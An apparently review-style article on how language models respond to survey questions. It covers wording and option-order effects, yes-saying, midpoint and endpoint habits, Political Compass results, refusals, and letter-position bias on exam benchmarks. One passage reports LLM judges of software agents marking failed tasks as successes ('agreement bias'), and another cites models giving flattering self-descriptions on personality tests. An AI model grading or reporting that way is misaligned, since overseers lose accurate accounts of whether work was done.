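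The measure penalizes models whose replies vary. If a model were evenly split between two options and unaffected by typos, two batches of 25 replies to the same question would have matching counts of each option only about 11% of the time, which would put the model near the bottom of the table. The small Llama models varied most when they answered one question repeatedly. The scores of the two smallest, which ranged from 0% to 16% on single changes, therefore reflect noise as well as sensitivity, and the two effects cannot be separated using these scores.

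The order effect is harder to dismiss, because it had the same direction in all nine models. Every model chose the first answer of the original scale more often when the scale was reversed and that answer came last, although Rupprecht and colleagues had expected models to favour the top of the list. The increase ranged from 4.6% for Llama 3.2 1B to more than 2,000% for Llama 3.1 8B, with 27% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 118% for Llama 3.3 70B in between. These are relative changes, so they can be very large when an option was rarely chosen at first. A rise from 2% to 42% of replies is an increase of 2,000%, while a rise from 40% to 50% is an increase of 25%.

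Rupprecht and colleagues call this a recency bias and compare it with how people answer when a list is read aloud to them, but position may not be the cause. Reversing a scale also renumbered it, so "Very important" went from number 1 at the top to number 5 at the bottom. A model that favours high numbers would therefore produce the same result as one that favours the end of the list. *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, which found a similar lean towards later options in a small Microsoft model, also compares only original and flipped scales. If the lean does come from position, it is the opposite of what people do on written questionnaires, where they favour the top of the list.

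The models showed the remaining human biases only in some cases. Offering a middle answer pulled the average reply of Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral 7B towards the centre, as it does with people, but the other small models reacted inconsistently or not at all. Removing "Don't know" hardly changed the larger models' answers and moved those of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B slightly towards the centre. The plea not to refuse had no effect on the larger models or slightly reduced their refusals, but it increased refusals across most topics in the two Chinese models, Qwen2.5 7B and Yi 1.5 6B. Qwen also failed to give a usable answer to 91.3% of the questions about elections, even in their original wording. This is more likely to come from its developer's restrictions on political topics than from a bias it shares with human respondents.

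The same group has since helped build software for these checks. *QSTN* (2025) presents a tool that reverses or shuffles options and questions, and generates paraphrases, before a researcher runs a questionnaire on a model.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

Nobody seems to have run the full set of 2023 experiments on current models, but several newer studies repeat parts of it. *BiAxisBias* (2026) also measures how often answers change when the wording stays the same, a baseline that the robustness shares above lack. Eight models judged 40 statements under five equivalent wordings of the question. Two calls disagreed 7.0% of the time when their wording differed and 4.2% of the time when it was identical, so most of the apparent wording effect was ordinary variation between runs. The remaining difference may not be real. Its interval excludes zero when the analysis resamples individual pairings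 of model and statement, but includes zero once the analysis allows for there being only eight models and 40 statements.

Option order also has a small average effect in some recent models. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a study of how six models respond when a user challenges their verdict, asked each item 21 times with the options in one order and 12 times in the other. The first-listed option gained 2.1 points. In 82.7% of the pairings of a model with an item, all 33 replies were the same, so order made no difference. If the 2.1 points are an average over every pairing, the order effect in the other 17.3% is about 12 points, as one would expect if order mainly affects undecided models. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini was an exception, with order effects of up to 23.3 points when it had to answer yes or no. Most models were sure of their verdict on most of these items, so the low average is weak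 evidence about evenly balanced items, such as the dilemmas on which Won and colleagues found Claude Opus 4.8 giving the same letter in both orders.

Pollsters have long known that the order of whole questions matters too. In a 1997 Gallup poll that David Moore analysed in *Measuring New Types of Question-Order Effects* (2002), 50% of Americans called Bill Clinton honest and trustworthy when the question about him came first, and 57% did when it followed the same question about Al Gore. Gore's figure fell from 68% to 60% when he came second. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) puts similar questions to language models, including a version with Tony Blair and Gordon Brown in place of the American politicians, which makes it less likely that a model is repeating a famous poll. The QQ equality is a pattern psychologists have found in human surveys,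 in which the share of people who say yes to one question and no to the other is about the same whichever question comes first. A model satisfies it trivially if it gives the same fixed answers in both orders.

*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) asked models and people about affordable housing near them and farther away, and randomized which question came first. Question order shifted the main measure of how much proximity matters by 0.367 in both Qwen and Llama, 0.163 in Mistral, 0.100 in Gemma 3 and 0.036 in people. The human shift was not distinguishable from zero. Its interval is wide enough to include the shifts in Mistral and Gemma 3, but not those in Qwen and Llama. When the researchers pooled both question orders, Qwen matched the human result on this measure despite its large order effect, but its answers by political party did not match.

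## Agree-disagree scales: saying yes, picking the middle, picking the ends

Many survey questions ask respondents to rate a statement on a scale, for instance from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Researchers call this a Likert scale, after the psychologist Rensis Likert, and most personality tests use one. Because every statement comes with the same five answers, a model with one fixed habit can give a valid reply to all of them. A tendency to agree (acquiescence bias), to pick the middle of the scale (midpoint bias) or to pick its ends (endpoint bias) can each distort the answers in a different way.

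### One constant answer, scored two ways

Suppose a personality test measures agreeableness with five statements such as "I sympathise with other people's feelings". A model that answers 4 out of 5 every time averages 4.0 and scores as agreeable. If the test also includes five statements that describe the opposite, such as "I insult people", an agreeable person should reject them, so the tester scores an answer x as 6 − x. Each of the model's 4s on these statements then counts as 2, and the ten items average 3.0, which is neither agreeable nor disagreeable. The model's answers also contradict each other, because it agreed both that it sympathises with people and that it insults them.

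Psychologists call the original statements forward-keyed and the opposite ones reverse-keyed. If a model answers 4 to both, it may be agreeing with everything or simply favouring the number 4. Reversing the scale, so that 1 means "strongly agree" and 5 means "strongly disagree", separates these explanations. A model that always agrees switches to 2, while a model that favours the number 4 keeps answering 4, which now means "disagree". The table shows the answers each habit would produce, converted so that 5 always means strong agreement.

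| Habit | Forward-keyed items | Reverse-keyed items | Forward-keyed, scale reversed | Reverse-keyed, scale reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable, answers by content | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Always agrees | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Always gives the number 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Always picks the middle | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Agreeable, always picks an end | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Neither test catches a midpoint habit, because the centre of a scale stays the centre when the scale is reversed. A model that always picks the midpoint looks the same as one that has considered each statement and reached a neutral view. A model that turns every mild view into an extreme one also passes both tests, but its score is exaggerated. To detect these habits, researchers need an outside comparison, such as how often people choose the middle and the ends, or items with a known correct rating.

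### Whether models lean to yes or to no

Braun looked for acquiescence in the simplest case, yes-or-no questions. He took 7,602 questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish and worded each one five ways. For a contract clause, the neutral version asked what kind of clause it was and offered "Valid" or "Void". The others asked "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?", "Don't you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" Four open models and GPT-4o answered every version, with instructions to reply in one word.

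Braun included "don't you agree" because Tjuatja and colleagues had used similar phrases, but he considers it a poor test of acquiescence. It is not always clear whether a "yes" to such a question means agreement or disagreement, and survey research shows that the negative opening changes people's answers. In his English data, all five models answered "yes" more often to "don't you agree" than to "do you agree", by 4 to 8 percentage points.

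In English, every model chose the first option (in the example, "valid") less often when asked the plain yes/no question than when asked the neutral one, and answers equivalent to the second option rose by 31% to 203%. In German and Polish, the changes went in both directions. With the "disagree" wording, where "no" means that the clause is valid, four of the five models still answered "no" more often than they had chosen the second option in the neutral version. Braun concluded that the models favour the word "no" whether it expresses agreement or disagreement.

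That comparison uses the wrong baseline. Answering "no" to "do you disagree" is equivalent to choosing the first option, so a bias towards "no" should push its share above the first option's share in the neutral version. In all five models it fell well below. Braun's counts also allow a direct test. A model that answers by content answers "yes" to exactly one of "do you agree" and "do you disagree", so its two shares of "yes" should add up to 100%. The table shows these shares and their sums for the 3,394 English questions, with sums calculated before rounding.

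| Model | First option, neutral wording | "Yes" to "do you agree" | "Yes" to "do you disagree" | Sum of the "yes" shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 67% | 59% | 126% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80% | 42% | 78% | 120% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88% | 75% | 53% | 128% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 38% | 92% | 130% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 42% | 57% | 98% |

By this test, four of the models lean toward "yes" and GPT-4o hardly leans at all. Position bias may explain the drop from the neutral wording, because the neutral question always listed the same option first, which could have inflated that option's share, and the yes/no versions had no such list. Confusion over the word "disagree" could also explain part of the excess. Braun notes that he used one prompt per wording and only legal texts. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some models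 are strongly biased toward "yes" and others toward "no".

### Reversed items in attitude and personality tests

Balanced questionnaires, which contain both forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, make it easier to separate a habit of agreeing from an opinion. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of language models as substitutes for human survey respondents, averages the raw answers to the two kinds of item before any reverse scoring. An opinion raises the answers to one kind and lowers the answers to the other, so it largely cancels out, while a habit of agreeing raises both. The audit then subtracts the human average from the model's and divides by the standard deviation among people.

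A later audit, *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), reports a balanced index of this kind for newer models. The median generative language model was 0.21 human standard deviations from the human average, a small shift. The audit's "decision models" ranged from −0.27 to +3.54.

In several decision models, almost all of the shift toward agreement came from reverse-keyed items, while answers to forward-keyed items stayed closer to people's. A general habit of agreeing would have raised both, unless the forward-keyed answers were already near the top of the scale. *Probable but Not Valid* therefore attributes the pattern mainly to models misreading reversed or negated statements. All the models it tested separated the two kinds of item less sharply than people did. Reverse-keyed items reveal yes-saying, but they add errors when a respondent misses the reversal.

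Personality research faces the same problem when it compares many models. Suppose each model has a trait level t and a tendency to agree a. Its score on the forward-keyed half of a test is t + a, and its score on the other half, after reverse scoring, is t − a. If t and a are unrelated across models and have variances T and A, the correlation between the two halves is

(T − A) / (T + A).

If the tendency to agree varies as much across models as the trait does, the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed halves of the test are uncorrelated. If its variance is three times the trait's, the correlation is −0.5. A test with only forward-keyed items would look perfectly consistent in both cases, because every item would contain the same sum of trait and tendency to agree (t + a). Testers normally take such consistency to mean that the items measure one trait, but here it would come partly or mostly from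 yes-saying.

*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) argues that models' apparent personalities come mostly from how researchers measure them. *Machine individuality* (2026) aims to separate real differences between models from response bias.

Balanced items do not detect a model that picks the most flattering answer. Such a model agrees that it sympathises with people, denies that it insults them, and gets a high, consistent agreeableness score. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (Weeber, Hinz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Salecha and colleagues found this kind of social desirability bias in models' answers to personality questionnaires in 2024. A model trained to be polite may well be agreeable in conversation too, but a model that only describes itself as agreeable would get the same score.

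### Turning the scale around

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* shows how much the direction of a scale can affect answers. The researchers told a small Microsoft model to answer World Values Survey questions as one of ten kinds of person, such as a liberal, a conservative or someone born and raised in Germany. They reversed the scale for a random half of the 500 replies to each question, then converted all answers to a range from 0 to 1. The average answer was 0.17 to 0.23 higher with the original scale, depending on the persona.

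The choice of persona mattered much less than the direction of the scale. The liberal and conservative personas averaged 0.48 and 0.44 on the original scale, and 0.26 and 0.27 on the reversed one. An average over so many subjects probably wouldn't separate liberals from conservatives by much anyway. Still, comparing one persona's answers on the original scale with another's on the reversed scale would mostly measure the effect of reversing the scale.

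To fix this, the researchers kept the half-and-half design and converted the reversed answers back before analysis. The average then no longer depends on the direction of the scale, provided the pull is equally strong both ways. But the conversion does not correct the spread of the answers. A model that always picks the last of five options would produce half 5s and half 1s after conversion, which average 3 but look like a population split between two extremes. By a rough calculation, the gap of about 0.21 between the halves in this study added at least 0.011 to the variance of the persona answers. The total variance was 0.075, so about a seventh of the apparent diversity of opinion came from mixing the two scale directions.

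Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025), in *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, used the spread in models' answers to discard unreliable measurements. They gave 15 models the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, nine statements that people rate from 1 to 7. Five are about impartial beneficence, such as whether it is wrong to keep money one doesn't need, and four are about instrumental harm, such as whether innocent people must sometimes die so that more can be saved. The original instructions label only the points 1, 4 and 7. The researchers wrote six new versions that list every option, some with numbers and some with words, and included inverted versions in which 7 means "strongly disagree". They ran each version ten times and averaged the results.

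A model that always answered 7 would average 4 under this design, with a standard deviation of 3, the largest possible on the scale. Falcon 40B, an open model, had a standard deviation of 2.76 on beneficence, though its average of 4.27 looks like mild support. The researchers discarded five of the 30 results, including this one, as too inconsistent, using a cut-off they chose by eye from a histogram.

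Inverting the scale does not remove yes-saying, and agreement counts as endorsement on all nine statements. But yes-saying can't fully explain the results, because a model that agreed with everything would have scored high on both beneficence and harm, and most of the models endorsed beneficence and rejected harm. Google's Gemma 7B averaged 6.14 on beneficence and 2.42 on harm, while ordinary people had averaged 3.65 and 3.31.

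Weeber and colleagues apply the reversal to a different kind of measurement. In one of their four experiments, a model plays a landlord and rates from 1 to 5 how likely it is to invite an applicant to a viewing. The researchers vary the applicant's gender, sexual orientation, job and other details, and estimate how much each changes the rating. They ask with the original scale and again with the verbal labels reversed but the numbers left in place. Using both versions cancels any pull towards high numbers and any pull towards the end of the list.

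A constant shift in ratings affects bias estimates less than it affects average ratings, because adding half a point to every applicant's rating leaves the differences between applicants unchanged. But a model that gives every applicant a 4 would appear free of prejudice, because its ratings would show no differences.

### Always choosing the centre

A midpoint habit matters most when researchers measure how close a model's values are to those of particular groups. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared ten models with 50,116 people in the European Social Survey, which covered 29 European countries and Israel. They asked each model every question 20 times and took its most common answer. For a question with R possible answers, the similarity between a person and a model is

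1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / R.

An artificial respondent that always answers 3 on a five-point scale gets a similarity score of 1 with a person who also answers 3, 0.8 with a person who answers 2 or 4, and 0.6 with a person who answers 1 or 5. It therefore scores 0.6 both with someone who strongly agrees with every statement and with someone who strongly disagrees with every statement. It scores 0.87 with a moderate person whose answers are evenly divided between 2, 3 and 4, even though it has no outlook to share with that person. Its score depends only on how far a person's answers are from the middle of the scale.

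The gap of 0.27 between the invented moderate and extreme respondents is three times the largest gap Wightman and colleagues found between countries, which was 0.09 between Sweden and Bulgaria. Because real groups differ much less in how extreme their answers are, the researchers tested how much the effect mattered in their data. They compared the artificial midpoint respondent with each social group across the whole survey, and it appeared closer to some groups than to others. This pattern could not reproduce the main findings, such as the models' greater similarity to richer and better-educated people, but it may have contributed to the results for some groups.

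Two of the ten models behaved somewhat like the artificial respondent. According to the appendix, these were Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral Large, whose similarity to a person fell clearly as that person's answers became more extreme. The main text, however, lists Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large as the models that tend to answer at the midpoint. Opus 4.6 gave the same answer in all 20 runs on 76.9% of the questions, the highest share of any model. Repeated sampling would therefore suggest that it held firm views, even on questions where it chose the middle of the scale.

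Opus 4.7, Mistral Large and Opus 4.6 also had the three highest similarity scores with the population as a whole, between 0.70 and 0.75, compared with 0.58 for GPT-5.5. Middle answers raise this score because they are never far from anyone's answer. If people's answers are spread evenly over a five-point scale, always answering 3 scores 0.76 on average, always answering 4 scores 0.72, and always answering 5 scores 0.60. So a high overall score could reflect cautious answers as well as shared values. Wightman and colleagues warn against reading much into the absolute scores, which changed when they resampled the models' answers. The differences between groups stayed stable.

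### Graders that avoid the ends, and graders that favour the top

Many models use the ends of a scale much less than people do. In *Probable but Not Valid*, 27% of people's answers were at either end, compared with 2.4% for gpt-5.4-mini and at most 19.6% for the decision models. On an attitude survey, this could mean that a model holds milder views or that it avoids the ends whatever its view. Grading tasks can distinguish the two, because the model's grades can be compared with an independent score.

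In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet to score clock drawings, which doctors use to screen for cognitive impairment. Scores range from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate), and the test set had about 100 drawings for each score. The models gave too few 0s and 5s, often scoring a 0 drawing as 1 and a 5 drawing as 4. The effect remained when GPT-5 was shown 30 scored examples covering the whole scale, and when medical terms were removed from the prompt.

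An ordinary accuracy figure doesn't reveal this problem. GPT-5 came within one point of the human score on 92% of the drawings, about as often as the best model trained for the task. Zhang and colleagues counted a score of 3 or below as possible impairment, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 28% of the drawings that humans had given a 4 or 5 above that cutoff. It must have given 3 or less to at least 44 of the 100 perfect drawings. That is a much larger error than turning a 5 into a 4, so Gemini was harsh towards good drawings as well as reluctant to use the ends of the scale.

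Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, found the opposite problem when models judged whether software agents had completed tasks on websites, computers and robots, such as adding the cheapest opaque phone case to a shopping cart. The benchmarks' own scripts checked the true outcomes and supplied the correct verdicts. Across more than 13 model families, the judges' verdicts clustered at the favourable end, and some judges caught only half of the failures. The researchers call this agreement bias. It persisted across more than 28 prompt designs and was worse when the judge could answer only "success" or "failure".

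One remedy is to have the judge model describe what success would look like before it sees what the agent did, and then evaluate the agent against that description. This improved failure detection by up to 25 percentage points, which suggests that the judges often had the knowledge to spot a failure but did not apply it when they saw the agent's work.

Psychologists often treat response style, such as a habit of agreeing, as a trait that a person carries from one questionnaire to the next. The grading results do not support treating it that way in language models, because their errors vary with the task and the available answers. A binary verdict has no middle option, and an agent's record of its own steps may persuade a judge in a way that a patient's drawing cannot. A correction learned on one task can therefore make scores worse on another. Stretching the clock scores outwards, so that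 1 becomes 0 and 4 becomes 5, would undo much of their compression, but it would also turn an overgenerous 4 for a failed web task into a perfect 5.

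## Political tests with and without fixed answer options

Respondents to the Political Compass Test choose "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree" for each of 62 propositions, with no middle option. The propositions cover the economy, the nation, personal values, wider society, religion and sex, and include "The rich are too highly taxed" and "All authority should be questioned". The website, which has offered the test since 2001, weights the answers and returns two scores. The economic score runs from −10 (left) to +10 (right), and the social score from −10 (libertarian) to +10 (authoritarian).

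Researchers gave ChatGPT the Political Compass Test within weeks of its release in late 2022 and reported that it leaned left and libertarian. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found 12 works that had used the test on language models by February 2024. All 12 tested a version of GPT-3.5, and in most of them it scored between −7 and −3 on the economic scale and between −6 and −4 on the social scale.

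Ten of the 12 studies used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four answers. The other two let the model write freely and used a classifier to label the text as agreement or disagreement. They were the only two that placed GPT-3.5 outside the left-libertarian quarter of the chart. The first put it at about (0, −4), although a forced-choice study had put the same version, text-davinci-003, at about (−5, −5). The second translated the test into Bangla and got (2, 3), which is right-wing and authoritarian, so the language may explain that result as much as the format does.

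### What chance or a habit of agreeing could produce

The website does not publish its weights. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, recovered them by submitting 372 random sets of answers and fitting a linear model to the resulting scores. Only 18 propositions count towards the economic score, while 43 count towards the social score and one counts towards neither. Switching an answer from one extreme to the other changes the economic score by 1.11 points on average and the social score by 0.47, so a few heavily weighted answers determine a model's economic score.

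Debevc and colleagues calculated from the weights that random answers would scatter around the centre with a variance of 3.91 on the economic axis and 1.54 on the social axis, or standard deviations of about 2.0 and 1.2 points. Random answers would almost never produce a score of (−5, −5), but they would often produce an economic score of −1.5.

A position-locked model also scores at the centre after counterbalancing, just as its census answers came out even, so a central score does not prove moderate views. A model that always agrees can score away from the centre, because the political meaning of agreeing differs from one proposition to the next. Hartmann and colleagues, who got (−7, −5) for ChatGPT in 2023, also ran the test with negated propositions. ChatGPT stayed in the left-libertarian quarter but scored much closer to the centre, so some of its apparent lean may have come from a habit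 of agreeing or from misreading the negations.

### Answers without an instruction to choose

Röttger and colleagues gave the propositions to ten chat models, listing the four options but not telling the models to pick one. They counted an answer as valid only if it chose a single option. Both versions of GPT-4, one of two versions of GPT-3.5, and Zephyr, an open model built on Mistral 7B, gave no valid answers. The other version of GPT-3.5 gave one. The Llama 2 models gave between 6.5% and 45.2% valid answers, and two versions of Mistral 7B gave 71.0% and 75.8%.

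Two of the researchers then read 100 of the invalid answers. In 95, the model said it could not express an opinion, but it usually discussed the proposition anyway. It argued for both sides in 63 answers and for one side in 22, and it refused to answer in only 6. Forced-choice prompts therefore mostly suppress balanced discussion, which the test cannot score.

Röttger and colleagues also tried four instructions of increasing force. The mildest told the model to answer only with the label, and the strongest added that the user would otherwise lose their job and their grandmother would die. The GPT-3.5 models gave at least 80.6% valid answers under these instructions, while the GPT-4 models gave few or none. The Llama 2 models complied with the plain instructions but stopped answering when the prompt threatened consequences. Because a prompt that gets valid answers from one model can get none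 from another, comparing several models under one prompt may leave out the least compliant ones.

### One proposition in three formats

When the prompt only listed the answer options, the newer GPT-3.5 gave a valid answer to one of 62 propositions. When told to pick an option "or I will lose my job", it agreed with the proposition "Sex outside marriage is usually immoral" if the question asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed if the question asked for its "view". In the free-text format, the prompt sets a scene, such as a blog post, a podcast or a reporter in the street, and asks for a clear stance. GPT-4 then sorts the model's reply into agreement, disagreement or neither. In a sample of 200 replies, GPT-4's sorting matched the researchers' own in 99% to 100% of cases.

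Röttger and colleagues tested the two models that had given the most valid answers, using ten wordings in each format. The counts in the table are out of 62 propositions.

| Result | GPT-3.5 (version 1106) | Mistral 7B (version 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Valid answer, options listed, no instruction to choose | 1 | 47 |
| Valid answer, told to choose | 61 | 62 |
| Agreed under one wording, disagreed under another, fixed options | 23 | 14 |
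| Agreed under one wording, disagreed under another, free text | 13 | 10 |
| Mostly agreed with fixed options, mostly disagreed in free text | 19 | 23 |
| Mostly disagreed with fixed options, mostly agreed in free text | 0 | 0 |

On one proposition, Mistral agreed under all ten fixed-option wordings and disagreed under all ten free-text prompts. With fixed options, changing only the wording moved each model by about three points on the chart. GPT-3.5 went from (−1.5, −1.9) when asked how it "perceives" the propositions to (−3.2, −4.4) when told to state its opinion. Those two positions are further apart than the ones the test's website gave Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. Even so, both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter under every wording.

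Röttger and colleagues report that free-text answers made the models more right-wing and more libertarian. On the economic scale, 4 of GPT-3.5's 6 changes (66.6%) and 7 of Mistral's 10 (70.0%) went from left to right. On the social scale, 11 of GPT-3.5's 13 changes (84.6%) and 9 of Mistral's 13 (69.2%) went from authoritarian to libertarian. The counts are calculated from the reported percentages and the totals of 19 and 23 changes. Except for the 11 of 13, splits this uneven could easily occur by chance.

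Every change also went from agreement to disagreement, so its political direction depended only on how the test worded the proposition. GPT-3.5 may have agreed too readily when it saw the options, or disagreed too readily when it wrote essays. Running negated propositions in both formats would help show whether either bias explains the changes, because a real change of opinion would then go from disagreement to agreement.

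### When the first token turns a refusal into an opinion

Fixed options cause a further problem when a researcher reads only the first-token probabilities. Suppose a model is about to write "I don't have personal opinions on this". It might give the token "I" a probability of 95%, "A" 3% and "B" 1%. The researcher ignores "I", rescales the probabilities of the two letters so that they sum to one, and records a 75% preference for "A", even though the model takes no side in its written reply.

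Wang and colleagues found that refusals accounted for much of the mismatch between first tokens and written replies. In one kind of refusal, the model picks the option "Refused", which Pew's questions include. One model did this to stay impartial when asked how much confidence it had in the French president Emmanuel Macron. In the other kind, the model ignores the options. For example, one replied that it had no personal opinions on the European Union, although the prompt had asked for a single letter. Together, the two kinds made up 51.4% of replies from the smallest Llama 2 model and under 10% from the largest. Santurkar and colleagues had reported few refusals in 2023, but they had left the "Refused" option out of the answers they considered.

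Written answers looked more stable than first-token choices. Wang and colleagues asked each question with the options in ten shuffled orders and measured the entropy of the ten answers, which is lower when the answers are more consistent. When they asked for a single letter, the smallest Llama 2 model's entropy was 0.94 for first-token choices and 0.38 for written answers. Its frequent refusals may account for part of the written answers' stability, because a model that refuses in every order is perfectly consistent. Across all prompts, written answers were more consistent in five of the six models. *Look at the Text* found that the two methods were about equally stable for Mistral, the only model it tested whose first token matched its written answer.

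### Counting non-response as data

Survey researchers call a missing or declined answer non-response, and how they handle it can change a result. In his 2024 study of 24 models, David Rozado repeated each prompt up to ten times until he got a valid answer, and chose an answer at random if he never got one. When a model usually declines to answer, repeating the prompt discards its usual reply and keeps its rare choices, while random answers pull the score towards the centre.

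*Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (Wachter, Radloff and colleagues, 2025) includes non-responses in its analysis. The researchers wrote 105 statements on American economic and social issues and collected 105 free-text replies to each statement from each of six models: GPT-3.5, Llama 3.2 1B, and a left-wing and a right-wing version of each that they had trained. Another language model sorted the replies into four levels of agreement or "prefer not to answer".

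They used item response theory, which psychologists developed to estimate a person's ability and a question's difficulty together. The first stage models whether a reply avoids the question. In its standard form, the probability of avoidance is

P(avoids) = exp(α(θ − β)) / (1 + exp(α(θ − β))),

where θ is the model's position on the scale, β is the position at which avoiding becomes as likely as answering, and α is how sharply the statement separates models that avoid it from models that don't. The second stage takes only the replies that chose a side and estimates how far they lean left or right, allowing the step from "agree" to "strongly agree" to differ in size between statements.

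GPT-3.5 avoided answering in 92.55% of its replies and Llama 3.2 1B in 55.02%, while their left-wing and right-wing versions did so in 0.42% to 12.56%. In the second stage, each original model fell between its left-wing and right-wing versions. Wachter and colleagues conclude that ordinary chat models mostly avoid ideology and that tests with forced scales overstate their bias.

The avoidance rates support the first half of that conclusion better than the second. Wachter and colleagues did not give the models the same statements with fixed options, so they did not measure how much forcing a choice changes the answers. GPT-3.5's lean was estimated from the 7.45% of replies that took a side, about 820 of 11,025, and these may come from unusually easy statements. A model that scores between two deliberately partisan models could also still lean moderately either way. Wachter and colleagues call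 the work a pilot, and both original models were small or old by 2026 standards.

Outside politics, non-response can reverse a ranking of models. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) used questions that give too little information to identify the person meant, so the correct answer is "unknown". With fixed options, Mistral 7B had the highest stereotype score, at 16.4%. In free text, it nearly always said that the answer was unknown, and its score was the lowest, at 1.4%.

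### Fixed options and open text in newer models

Debevc and colleagues gave the Political Compass Test to eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models in 14 languages. They sampled 300 combinations of wording, answer format, option order and other features, and averaged the scores. Most models still leaned left and libertarian. Scores shifted considerably with the wording of the instruction, the language, the answer format, and whether a model could write about a proposition before choosing an option. The smallest models scored near the centre, but Debevc and colleagues warn that this may reflect the models responding only weakly to the propositions' content.

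*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) compared answer formats on ten newer models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. It studied ideological mimicry, in which a model shifts its stance towards the politics that a user's words suggest. One version of a question might say "undocumented migrants" and the other "illegal immigrants". In other pairs, the question contained a political assumption, such as that immigration strains public services or that it helps the economy grow. The models answered on a five-point scale and, separately, in up to 50 words of open text. Three of the ten models then scored all the open text on the same scale, without being told which model had written it.

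For the seven open-weight models, scores from the five-point scale and open text correlated at 0.58 and fell on the same side of the scale in 70.6% of cases. Scoring error explains some of the disagreement, since human raters and the three judge models placed a text on the same side 80.5% of the time. Changing the terms reversed the side a model took in 24.0% of pairs on the five-point scale and 9.8% in open text, although the open-text figure ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on which judge scored it. On the five-point scale, changing the terms reversed GPT-6 Luna's side in 20.9% of pairs, compared with at most 0.9% for the two other closed models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

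Terminology affected answers on the fixed scale more than open-text answers in nine of the ten models, but built-in assumptions affected open-text answers more in eight. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues had predicted larger effects in open text for both, and they caution that the tasks differ. On the scale, a model rates a statement that contains the assumption, while in open text it can argue from the assumption for 50 words.

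Refusals also remained. When the prompt described the user, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave usable ratings for only 59% of prompts, even after up to five retries, and it failed more often for users described as conservative than for those described as liberal. An average over the usable answers would therefore give liberal users too much weight.

### Whether the options create the stance or caution hides it

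Some researchers argue that fixed options create stances. Röttger and colleagues, for example, argue that if a model picks a side only when forced to, its choice is weak evidence about the model. On this view, a forced stance should vanish or change once the model can write freely. The opposite view is that developers train models to sound cautious, so free text hides a political lean that fixed options reveal. In that case, free text should show the same lean when the prompt demands a stance.

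Röttger and colleagues' free-text prompts required GPT-3.5 to take a stance, and it stayed neutral in only 8.7% of its replies. Its majority answer still reversed between multiple choice and free text on 19 propositions, which caution can't explain. It did not reverse on the other 43, so the answer options alone can't have created those stances. Wachter and colleagues removed nearly all avoidance by training models further to be partisan, but this also taught the models new opinions, so their answers don't reveal which opinions the original models avoided stating.

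*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends fixed options because they allow consistent comparisons across many models and because Rozado had found that models lean the same way on different political tests. But most such tests also make the respondent choose from a list, so any error caused by the list would appear in their results too. The paper concedes that its results describe positions on the test rather than unconstrained political reasoning.

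The libertarian lean has the better evidence across formats. Röttger and colleagues found it in both models they examined under all ten fixed-option wordings, and it grew stronger in the models' free-text answers. The free-text study that put GPT-3.5 at the economic centre also found a libertarian lean. The Bangla translation result is the exception.

The models still lean left economically when the wording or option order changes, but this lean is less certain in free text. GPT-3.5's answers moved right on four economic propositions and left on two, a net shift of two propositions. Going from one extreme answer to the other on a proposition changes the score by about 1.1 points, so the net shift could change GPT-3.5's score by at most roughly two points. Its economic score with fixed options was between −1.5 and −3.2, so it could have ended up near the centre or still somewhat to the left.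 Mistral's net shift of four propositions could change its score by at most about four and a half points, from a starting score between −3.6 and −6.0.

Stances on single issues are less stable than either lean. Describing the same thing in opposite terms moved the 2026 models' average answer by 1.10 points out of five on Gaza and 1.01 on gun control, but by only 0.28 on immigration.

Which format to trust also depends on the use. Someone who asks a chatbot about taxes will read paragraphs, so a test with open-ended answers is closer to what that person sees. Fixed options are a better match for a program that labels posts as hateful or acceptable, because the model has to choose one. When Debevc and colleagues gave models political roles and had them label hate speech, the roles had only a modest effect on the results compared with the size of the model or the group the post was about.

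## How a pull towards a letter or position arises inside the network

When a model picks "A" on an opinion question, a researcher can't check whether "A" was the better answer. Exam questions have an answer key, so a researcher can move the correct option from A to D and see whether the model's score changes. Any change can't be due to the question's content, which stays the same.

### Moving the correct answer

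Zheng and colleagues ran this test on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects. They put the correct answer to every question under "A", then under "B", "C" and "D", and measured accuracy each time.

| Model | Original order | Correct answer always A | Always B | Always C | Always D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama-30B | 53.1% | 68.2% | 54.1% | 50.1% | 41.2% |
| falcon-inst-40B | 51.5% | 38.3% | 38.9% | 55.7% | 69.1% |
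| gpt-3.5-turbo | 67.2% | 65.3% | 68.5% | 74.2% | 60.9% |
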